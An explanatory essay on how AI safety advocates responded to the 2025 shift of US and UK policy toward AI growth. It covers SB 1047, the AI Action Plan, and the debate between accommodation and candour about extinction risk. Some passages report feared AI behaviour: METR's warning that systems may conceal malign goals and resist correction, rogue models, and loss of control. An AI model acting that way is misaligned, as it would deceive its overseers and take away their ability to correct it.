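# Accommodation and opposition among AI safety advocates after the 2025 policy turn

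## AI safety advocacy before 2025 and the change in government policy

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press governments, companies or the public to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They range from computer scientists who advise ministers to volunteers who protest. In 2023 and 2024, the US and UK governments gave them considerable attention and set up new public bodies to address their concerns. In early 2025, both governments shifted their focus to AI growth, and advocates began to disagree about whether to work with the governments or campaign against them.

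"AI safety" is a loose term. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* applies it to measures against harms ranging from hiring software that marks down résumés containing the word "women" to AI-engineered pathogens. Campaigners on catastrophic risk worry mostly about the most severe of these harms. They fear both misuse, in which a model helps somebody make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and loss of control. The largest labs are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every task, including long-term planning, although experts do not understand how even present systems work inside. Gordon reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) that many of those experts worry people will badly misjudge how more powerful systems would act. Some advocates think superintelligence, meaning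 AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, could end in human extinction.

Specialists disagree about this. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning (the technique behind modern AI), have said publicly that extinction is a real risk. The third, Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Gordon wrote, thought people were "exploiting the fear about the technology".

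### Two public statements in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that year, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. If the labs did not act quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter warned of risks ranging from propaganda and job losses to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace humanity. More than 31,000 people signed it. The institute, a nonprofit, explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or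 on products already in use.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, took nearly the opposite approach with a one-sentence statement. Released on 30 May, it said that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The last three headed labs that the March letter had called on to stop. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

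The organizers deliberately kept the text short. They wrote in a preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). In a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to bring such risks "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice in politics without seeming extreme.

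The lab heads could sign the May sentence because anyone could sign it and keep training models. It was good at making the subject respectable, but it was useless as a commitment. The March letter had asked every lab to stop a particular kind of work at once, for at least six months, but it did not produce a pause either. When the six months ran out in September, the Future of Life Institute published a follow-up, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), whose title shows the demand moving from the labs to the legislators.

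### Advisers, institutes and a few protesters

Most advocacy in these two years was directed at policymakers rather than the public. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) had offered an explanation of when such work succeeds, drawing on research into "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share beliefs about their field and a common policy aim. These experts are most persuasive when the issue is salient but still uncertain, good data exist, and policy is at an early or technical stage. They also do better when they have access to decision-makers, their aims fit the norms of existing institutions, and they appear more credible and united than their rivals. AI safety advocates met many of these conditions in 2023. Belfield also warned that the terms of debate would become harder to change, that the subject could become politicized, and that the time left to influence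 policy might be running short.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Days later Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute, and SC Media UK recalled that the responsible minister presented it as the first state-backed body for advanced AI safety. The United States set up its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. According to *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy* (Haven, 2024), by November 2024 the US institute had an agreement with leading labs to test their models before and after release, and an international network of such institutes was about to hold its first meeting in San Francisco.

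Very little of this had the force of a statute. The Stimson Center, in *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (2025), describes Biden's order as regulating the federal government's own use of AI, without any AI-specific law behind it. The order affected private firms through safety requirements in government contracts, and the industry added voluntary promises. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the focus on extinction risk brought governments closer to the companies, since most safety work was voluntary and industry-led, and that it drew attention away from harms already happening. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a milder version of the second point alongside the Bletchley summit, calling for action on present threats as well as existential ones. Even someone who rejects AI Now's view of extinction risk can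 accept its description of these arrangements, which depended on the goodwill of the labs and of whoever held office.

A small protest movement formed alongside the advisers. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 and took its central demand from the March letter. On 13 May 2024, a week before the second AI summit, its supporters protested in thirteen countries. Gordon counted about twenty of them outside the government's technology department in London.

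### California's SB 1047

The most serious attempt in the United States to write these concerns into law was California's Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, the bill would have required developers to test such models for the ability to cause critical harm and to put guardrails in place. It would also have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers. Hinton, Bengio, and Elon Musk supported the bill. The outside groups that sponsored and promoted it were Economic Security Action California, the youth organization Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

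US groups often lobby through a separate "action fund" of this kind because the tax code does not let one organization both receive tax-deductible gifts and lobby freely. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can receive deductible gifts for its research but may do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts.

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024 after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out the changes on behalf of the Action Fund:

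- The planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, disappeared, and an existing state agency took over its main tasks.
- Developers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.
- The state could seek civil penalties only where a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care" against disaster, where the earlier text had demanded "reasonable assurance".

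A few amendments instead added requirements. For example, developers would have to publish their safety protocols, and auditors would face binding rules. But in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, Brookings judged that the change to "reasonable care" would likely reduce rigor in safety and increase legal certainty.

The concessions won some support. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic, which had opposed the earlier version, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, but that it was not certain of this. Much of the industry still opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom about the danger to California's "innovation economy". The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* and an earlier release, both from Senator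 Scott Wiener's office.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by cost and size, although smaller specialized models might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The August amendments did not resolve the objection about size, because the bill still used size to select models. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on firmer evidence and cited the US AI Safety Institute as one place where experts were gathering it. The institute was renamed eight months later. Advocates later drew opposite lessons from the bill's defeat.

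The bill also raised the question of preemption, Congress's power to override state laws with a federal law on the same subject. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, so states were free to act, and advocates saw them as the most likely source of binding rules. Companies disliked the prospect of following different rules in different states. In December 2024, a House task force on AI avoided the question by recommending further study. The first proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years came a few months later.

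### The turn of early 2025

The policy change began in London and took less than five months. On 13 January 2025 the UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), in which the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations for growing the AI sector and spreading AI through the economy. Ministers agreed to take all of them forward, two with reservations. The law firm Taylor Wessing noted in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) that the plan dealt less with safety than with productivity and cheaper public services. But Clifford still listed leadership on safety, through the AI Safety Institute, among the plan's "crucial prerequisites".

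US policy changed more sharply. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, the first day of his new term (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). Three days later he issued a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered that aim, and write an action plan within 180 days.

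Vice President JD Vance took the message abroad on 11 February, at the Paris summit that continued the Bletchley series. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and welcomed a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's conversations. He later dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a remark quoted by Hodges (2025) in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

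On 14 February the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic on AI in public services. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that the work on bias had been dropped. People who mainly feared catastrophe had lost less, since the government still held ten days later that risks might come "from the models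 themselves" as well as from malicious users, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025).

In March 2025, NIST told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. On 3 June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as an end to "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. CAISI would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The statement's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, the fear that most sets the safety advocates apart. CAISI would also resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

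### Accommodation and opposition

After these changes, advocates on both sides of the Atlantic faced opportunity-first governments, which put AI growth, adoption and competitiveness ahead of safety regulation. Accommodation means seeking influence by working with such a government on its priorities and using its language. Opposition means seeking influence through public pressure, protest, litigation or campaigns against government or industry plans. Belfield's definition of activism covers both, since it includes private talks with decision-makers as well as public campaigns.

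Haven's article, from two weeks after Trump's election, is an early and unusually explicit case of accommodation. Haven advised the network of safety institutes to stress existential and weapons-related risks, which Musk cared about, and to play down bias and fairness, topics that Trump and Musk both disliked. Haven also advised the institutes to describe themselves as a place to share testing methods, not as a source of regulatory constraints. CAISI's later emphasis on voluntary tests and weapons risks was fairly close to this advice, although Haven had expected the risk of extinction itself to be the selling point.

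Organizations are harder to sort than articles. On its record up to early 2025, the Center for AI Safety was the closest to accommodation because it wrote a one-sentence statement that lab chiefs could sign, and its Action Fund defended large concessions to industry. Yet it also sponsored a bill that much of the industry fought to the end. The Future of Life Institute was closer to opposition because it had publicly demanded a stop to specific AI work, though it also produced detailed policy recommendations. PauseAI was more oppositional still and held legal street protests, but its volunteers also spent much of their time writing to politicians and meeting them. Stop AI, which practices civil disobedience, was the most oppositional. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published by Transformer, traces Stop AI's founding in 2024 to a quarrel over tactics. According to PauseAI,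 Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started the group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action.

ControlAI, which began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, mixes the two strategies. It flew a blimp over the Bletchley summit and speaks bluntly about extinction, but it holds no demonstrations and takes its case to legislators in what Transformer calls an "inside game". It still criticizes other insiders, and its explanation of its plan includes more than 500 words criticizing Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work.

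## The case for working with opportunity-first governments, early 2025

Many AI safety advocates expected the most important years of AI development to fall within Donald Trump's second term, which runs until January 2029, and the argument for accommodation starts from that expectation. AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an essay from the weeks between Trump's election and his inauguration, that Republicans would have "broad governmental control" during a critical period for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Anyone who wanted the US government to act in those years would have to persuade Republicans.

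The next premise is that outsiders could do little to change what such a government wanted. AE Studio thought it very likely that Republicans would refuse any significant "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which followed the Paris summit, describes Washington policymakers who were taking advanced AI seriously for the first time but were wary of pursuing safety at the expense of innovation. If these priorities were largely fixed, advocates could still look for risk-reducing measures that officials wanted for their own reasons.

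They also had a reason not to wait for a friendlier government, since lost access is slow to regain. Dean Ball, the main writer of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, said in a Statecraft interview that September, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that influence in the White House depended less on job titles than on being someone colleagues wanted in the room. He also said that visiting agencies in person had been "enormously useful". When the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, closed, a commenter on *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* regretted the loss of relationships and reputation that had been hard to build. These remarks support the claim that trust takes time to build, but they don't show that officials shut out people who criticize them. Critics of accommodation soon objected that it meant giving up candor.

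### Measures that serve two purposes

Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set out three paths for advocates in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. The first is to raise political interest in safety, either by taking better arguments to decision-makers or by informing a public that will then press them. The second is to accept the current level of interest and look for proposals that reduce AI risk while they "genuinely serve other political or policy goals". The third is to prepare for when interest rises, perhaps after an accident or a startling new capability, by drafting regulation that has no chance of passing today. Whittlestone wanted advocates to follow all three at once, with the work divided among organizations.

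Accommodation is the second path, and she gave three examples of it:

- Governments can support technologies that defend against AI risks. AI might speed up vaccine development, for example, and so reduce the danger from AI-engineered pathogens. This suits officials who want growth and innovation.
- They can improve their own ability to monitor and understand AI, as the UK's institute does. The same work helps an innovation ministry spot useful trends and a security ministry spot foreign threats.
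- They can prepare for crises such as a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks on power or water systems. That would also build the capacity to notice early signs of something worse.

Whittlestone said advocates should not "shoehorn in" safety policies under the pretense of some other goal. A fair test is whether an official who gave no thought to extinction would still want the measure. Such an official would clearly want faster vaccines, but would not want a cap on the size of AI training runs in 2025. An advocate who believes in a cap therefore has to argue for it openly or wait for a better moment.

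Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, took a similar approach to the incoming US administration in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*. It was the first of three planned essays on tensions among Trump's goals, between innovation and safety, between competing with China and avoiding war, and between rapid economic change and the interests of the working and middle classes. The essay started from Trump's own statements. He wanted American leadership in AI but had also called the technology dangerous. Brundage argued that competition was already making companies cut corners, because they would not bear all the harm from the risks they took.

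Almost all of Brundage's suggestions offered officials something they might want. A federal law could set safety standards and clarify liability while replacing the "growing patchwork of state laws" that companies disliked. The government needed more AI experts, under whatever name it chose, since the US AI Safety Institute had only about ten research scientists. Prizes and purchase guarantees, modeled on the first Trump administration's vaccine program, could speed up safety research. The United States might even sell chips to authoritarian countries if the chips had location trackers and China agreed to verification. Brundage did not endorse every idea on the list. He also wrote plainly that the worst case was extinction, so advocates could accommodate officials in this way without staying silent about the danger.

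In the second essay, *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) asked for much more, an "AI deal" with China. They reasoned that export controls could delay China from building very powerful AI but not prevent it, because China had the engineers and would eventually get the computing power. Both countries would then have an interest in keeping either side's systems from causing a catastrophe. Each would need to verify the other's promises, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They appealed to Trump's liking for deals, his wish to be remembered as a peacemaker, and his remark in January about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". The proposal is a harder case for Whittlestone's condition because, although it matched things Trump had said about himself, his administration's stated aim was dominance.

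### Why the 2023 method stopped working

Both writers assumed that officials would listen to a well-made case, but Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, doubted it. He had already argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that the opening ChatGPT created was too small for the ambitions of those trying to use it. His *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, published on 17 February 2025, six days after Vance's Paris speech, explained why the methods of 2023 would not work again.

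In 2023, advocates had brought independent experts to leaders who knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. The experts did so and also advised some caution. Leicht's main example was Rishi Sunak, whose meetings with prominent safety advocates led to the Bletchley summit and the UK institute. By 2025, politicians knew more about AI and thought they knew even more than they did, so they had less use for briefings. The experts also no longer looked neutral. Anyone could look up an adviser's position on SB 1047, and many Republicans saw AI safety as part of Biden-era regulation.

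Without that method, advocates needed political leverage, and Leicht thought they had little. Voters told pollsters they favored safety rules but did not rank the issue among their priorities. Neither party had made it part of its platform. Quiet bipartisan deals were possible only for policies that involved only minor trade-offs, which excluded many safety demands.

Leicht's advice was uncomfortable for supporters of accommodation too. He argued that replacing the word "safety" with "security" while asking for the same things would fool nobody, and that advocates had hardly discussed which of their 2023 demands they would give up. He also warned them against "poisoned wins", such as broad state AI bills or alliances with environmentalists against data centers. He thought the safety movement would be blamed for every unpopular result, making a later change of course less believable, and that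 advocates should save their political capital. A week later, he called for a more varied set of safety organizations, which could take more risks and would leave the field less vulnerable.

Some evidence suggests that Leicht exaggerated how much politicians had learned. *The current bottleneck is political will* estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author met at international forums fell below the lowest level on a scale of engagement with AI risk, although 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. AE Studio also found that explaining the basics to Republican policymakers, such as how little developers understand their models' inner workings, still produced "oh shit" moments in 2024. But AE Studio attributed its reception partly to approaching Republicans as fellow conservatives, which fits Leicht's other claim rather well, since its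 advocates were not neutral experts.

### What access consists of

Public comment was the most open form of access. Early in 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked what should go into the Action Plan. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), counted 10,068 replies. Individuals sent about 93% of them. Most of these were very short and hostile, and nearly all were about copyright. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas.

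METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own, was blunt about the danger of AI but asked the government for much milder measures. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that AI systems would "plausibly end up with unintended and/or malign goals", conceal this, and resist attempts to correct them. It added that they were getting better at AI research itself, which could create a destabilizing feedback loop. METR wanted the government to help leading developers with security, write narrow standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, and track how far AI had taken over research inside the labs. It also asked officials to "prepare and consider" requirements such as outside oversight, for use if circumstances called for them, but it did not ask for an immediate binding limit on development.

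Advocates liked a fair amount of the finished plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed its attention to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, to standards from CAISI, and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's paper *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* lists six of the institute's priorities that the plan incorporated, including high-security data centers, CAISI evaluations and ways to check where exported chips end up. The six deal with smuggling, hacking, misuse and incident response, and none mentions loss of control.

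Groups could comment on the White House's AI Action Plan without committing to accommodation. In an April 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025), the Future of Life Institute's policy director offered recommendations for the plan, but also attacked AI companies' lobbying and drew lessons from tobacco. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported that AI safety groups also signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which put Americans' social and environmental needs ahead of the industry's wishes.

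Testing agreements provide deeper access, although to government scientists and not to advocates. The US institute, now called CAISI, made its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities and added three more companies on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess a model's underlying capabilities. This access is a real gain, and it continued under an administration that removed the word "safety" from the institute's name. However, NIST's announcement focuses on national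 security and "voluntary product improvements", and does not mention loss of control or any power to hold back a dangerous model.

The arrangement was also insecure. The American Institute of Physics reported that a bill to establish CAISI in statute was still "forthcoming", while the administration's 2026 budget proposed cuts at NIST. Companies could also get better access to the government than advocates could. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that in 2026 the White House gave a handful of technology firms details of a new framework for reviewing models, while advocacy groups had to write a letter asking it to publish the terms.

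Staff placements are the least visible form. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, pays for technology specialists to work in government. It has placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, as well as others in the White House and two departments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defense act. Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

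Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight still called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon's neutrality helps explain why offices of both parties accept its fellows, but it also keeps the program from claiming credit for those offices' bills.

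Finally, advocates use briefings to try to change what officials believe before asking them for anything. On 24 February 2025, CAIP held an exhibition in a House office building. According to CAIP (2025), teams from 14 universities showed members and staff how AI could design bioweapons or seize control of armed drones. AE Studio spoke with lawmakers privately and found that those who grasped the stakes began suggesting steps themselves, such as more money for the US institute. It assured conservatives that alignment did not require slower progress or limits on open-source models. It proposed a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, directed partly at neglected approaches to alignment. AE Studio works on such approaches itself, and it admitted that it had hesitated to lobby for them.

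The tone of such briefings varied with the occasion, even for the same speaker. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies for the AI Policy Network, told lawmakers that regulatory overcorrection had held back nuclear energy and recommended "smart guardrails" for AI, as Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported. At a House hearing on China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda took from his testimony that superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At a roundtable in April 2026, Beall warned about losing the country's competitive edge, while Republican congressman Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", according to an article reproduced in Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).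 By then, at least, some officials were ready for blunter language than the more cautious accommodationists had assumed.

### Whether small measures add up

*Best practices already exist* contains a good defense of modest requests. Model evaluations and incident reports are useful even to someone who thinks them inadequate, because they produce evidence on whether AI development is on track, and carrying them out will show whether they fall short. *How the AI Safety Community Can Counter Safety Washing*, by contrast, argues that gradual coalition-building is unlikely to be enough and recommends preparing for a sudden shift in opinion, most plausibly after an AI disaster. Whittlestone's third path allows for this, although Leicht pointed out that the first serious accident might itself be catastrophic.

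The defense works only if somebody can act on the evidence. A test that finds a dangerous capability does little good when the tester cannot delay the release and the developer chooses not to. METR's request for rules held in reserve was meant to address this, but the Action Plan was poorly suited to it. Ball described the plan as a "should" document with no "shalls". Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* found it unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations, and an American Enterprise Institute (AEI) commentary judged that the interpretability measures lacked urgency and scale. In 2025, the small measures mostly gave the government more information about the problem but little power to intervene.

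Winning officials over could also backfire. If advocates present safety as a way to stay ahead of China, the government may take AI very seriously and race harder. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* considers a scenario like this, in which a fully engaged government spends heavily on the race, and calls the resulting dynamics "pretty terrible". It still ranks that scenario above one in which the companies decide almost everything.

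### Whether officials would have done it anyway

Ball's account suggests that the public comments had little influence on the plan. He did most of the research behind it before he joined the White House, and about three-quarters of the text had taken shape by late April, about six weeks after METR's submission. He had also argued in November 2024 that a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he rated the risk of a model going rogue and attacking humanity as low but said that the risks of misuse were real. Given these views, the plan would probably have addressed biological weapons even without lobbying.

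Other officials had similar reasons of their own. Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, said in 80,000 Hours' *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* that parts of the government had long worried about cyber and biological threats. Many organizations also asked for the same things. IFP's analysis shows repeated calls for standard risk tests, interpretability research and a well-funded center of AI experts. Like IAPS, the Foundation for American Innovation recognized its own ideas in the result, and its *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* notes a match with an earlier recommendation on scientific data. When many organizations request something that officials already favor, a match between a comment and the final text is weak evidence that the comment had influence.

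Outside influence is easier to look for in a measure on which the government had no settled view, such as location verification for chips. Ball called it one of the plan's more controversial parts, and the plan directs officials only to explore it. Brundage had suggested location trackers in his first essay, where he thanked Ball for related discussions. This may be a case of outside influence, but other groups asked for the same thing, and the acknowledgment does not show who persuaded whom. Ball said people must arrive in the White House with ideas "fully baked," which suggests that such conversations matter most before an official takes the job. But he also said that some of the public comments had helped him a great deal, and gave the example of a set of submissions about electricity for data centers.

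## The dispute over access, candor and complicity, from mid-2025

In June 2025 Nate Soares accused many AI safety advocates in Washington of cowardice. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. He was about to publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that people who fear extinction should tell officials so. He thought those who talked about smaller problems instead were useless at best and harmful at worst.

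Soares argued that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so an adviser who acts as if it were shameful to fear extinction encourages the official to see it that way too. He thought an adviser who treats extinction as a serious and widely shared worry is more likely to get a serious hearing. He suggested asking dismissive listeners what they knew that the Nobel laureates, lab heads and leading researchers who were worried did not. That reply is weak against a well-informed listener, who can name eminent researchers who disagree, such as Yann LeCun.

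He also thought that a mild request looks suspicious beside a claim of extinction, because people who really believed that everyone was going to die would have little reason to ask companies for annual reports. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, Soares adds that substitute arguments tend to sound slightly off, because speakers are pressing an issue they consider secondary. Such arguments may also win the wrong policies. Rules against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop a race to superintelligence, and there may be no time to introduce the subject to officials gradually. The US government's testing agreements with AI developers fit this complaint fairly well, since they cover weapons and hacking but not loss of control.

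Officials have reason for suspicion mainly when an adviser hides a larger demand or presents a smaller one as enough. A commenter on the essay observed that a climate campaigner can want most carbon emissions to stop and still support subsidies for solar power. METR's comments on the AI Action Plan had similarly described the danger bluntly and asked for modest measures.

Finally, Soares believed that officials were readier for the subject than their advisers assumed. He described a dinner in late 2024 at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had a much bigger fear, that AI systems would repeatedly improve themselves until a superintelligence wiped out humanity. He thought this could begin within three years. Soares could not name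 the official, and people had told him that politicians at such dinners might be saying what their supporters wanted to hear.

### Bold content and rude tone

Soares's idea of courage concerned what people say, not how forcefully they say it. He recommended politely telling a senator that the senator did not have to agree, then giving one's honest reading of the evidence and offering to discuss it. In the meantime, the two could work together wherever their interests overlapped. An adviser could therefore follow his advice and still practice accommodation, as long as the shared project did not replace the adviser's real concern. Whittlestone similarly warned against disguising safety policies as something else.

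In the discussion below the essay, he gave examples of statements he considered courageous:

- The race to superintelligence is "ridiculously risky", and humanity should not be running it.
- The danger is not a tiny one, and "this is your most likely cause of death".
- Nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence, but I am trying to build it anyway because I think I will do it better than the next person.

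He contrasted them with statements he considered cowardly:

- We can all agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons.
- Even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention, because the consequences would be so large.
- In "some unlikely but extreme cases" AI companies put civilization at risk, and they should manage that risk.

Soares objected to the cowardly statements only when they came from people who believed that the danger was substantial or that superintelligence was the pressing problem. Someone who mostly fears bioweapons is being candid when they talk about bioweapons. His test therefore depends on whether a statement matches what the speaker believes, which outsiders often have to guess.

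### What the endorsements show

Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for his book, and he was fairly open about how he had collected it. He and Yudkowsky wrote to famous strangers, including Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and got few replies. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some of the officials praised the book privately. Soares and Yudkowsky did much better with people they could reach through a remote personal connection, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Soares recalled approaching only seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified endorsement and one had no time. They had tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

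The seven are the most useful part of this evidence because Soares said how many people he had asked. Even there, an endorsement did not always mean agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", though he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. Several of the other endorsers Soares lists were former senior government officials. Serving officials, who would have to vote for a policy or carry it out, mostly kept quiet in public.

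The endorsements show that a very blunt book did not put off serious people, including one who doubted its conclusion. Nobody sent the same readers a milder book, so the endorsements cannot show whether bluntness worked better than caution. The LessWrong moderator who chose Soares's essay for promotion on the forum found its argument "only moderately convincing" because it relied so heavily on the endorsements, which the authors had probably gathered for their strength and not as a representative sample. The moderator also wanted research on which kinds of rhetoric work with which audiences.

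Another commenter had tried the milder approach and spent about a year at PauseAI reconsidering it. The plan was to recruit people through their other worries about AI and persuade them about extinction risk later. The organizers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, and nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The commenter concluded that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it did. These were informal attempts aimed at the public, so they are weak evidence of how officials would respond, but they support Soares's suspicion that the milder message may not be very palatable.

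### Rival readings of SB 1047

Soares had been arguing for some time with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. During the drafting, Soares advised making the bill much more explicit about extinction and the need for regulation with real force. The friend took the veto as evidence that this advice was completely wrong, reasoning that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

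Soares drew the opposite lesson from what politicians had said about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would set the United States behind China, and JD Vance said it would entrench established technology companies, but neither was talking about extinction. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt at regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules of a normal industry to suit themselves, and that the bill's mildness had made this mistake more likely.

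The veto did not show which theory was right. Both predicted that a moderately demanding bill with little in it about extinction would fail, one because the bill demanded too much and the other because it explained too little. Soares admitted that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate" between their views. A better test would be to put a weaker bill, or one openly about extinction, before the same governor, with the same lobbyists opposing it.

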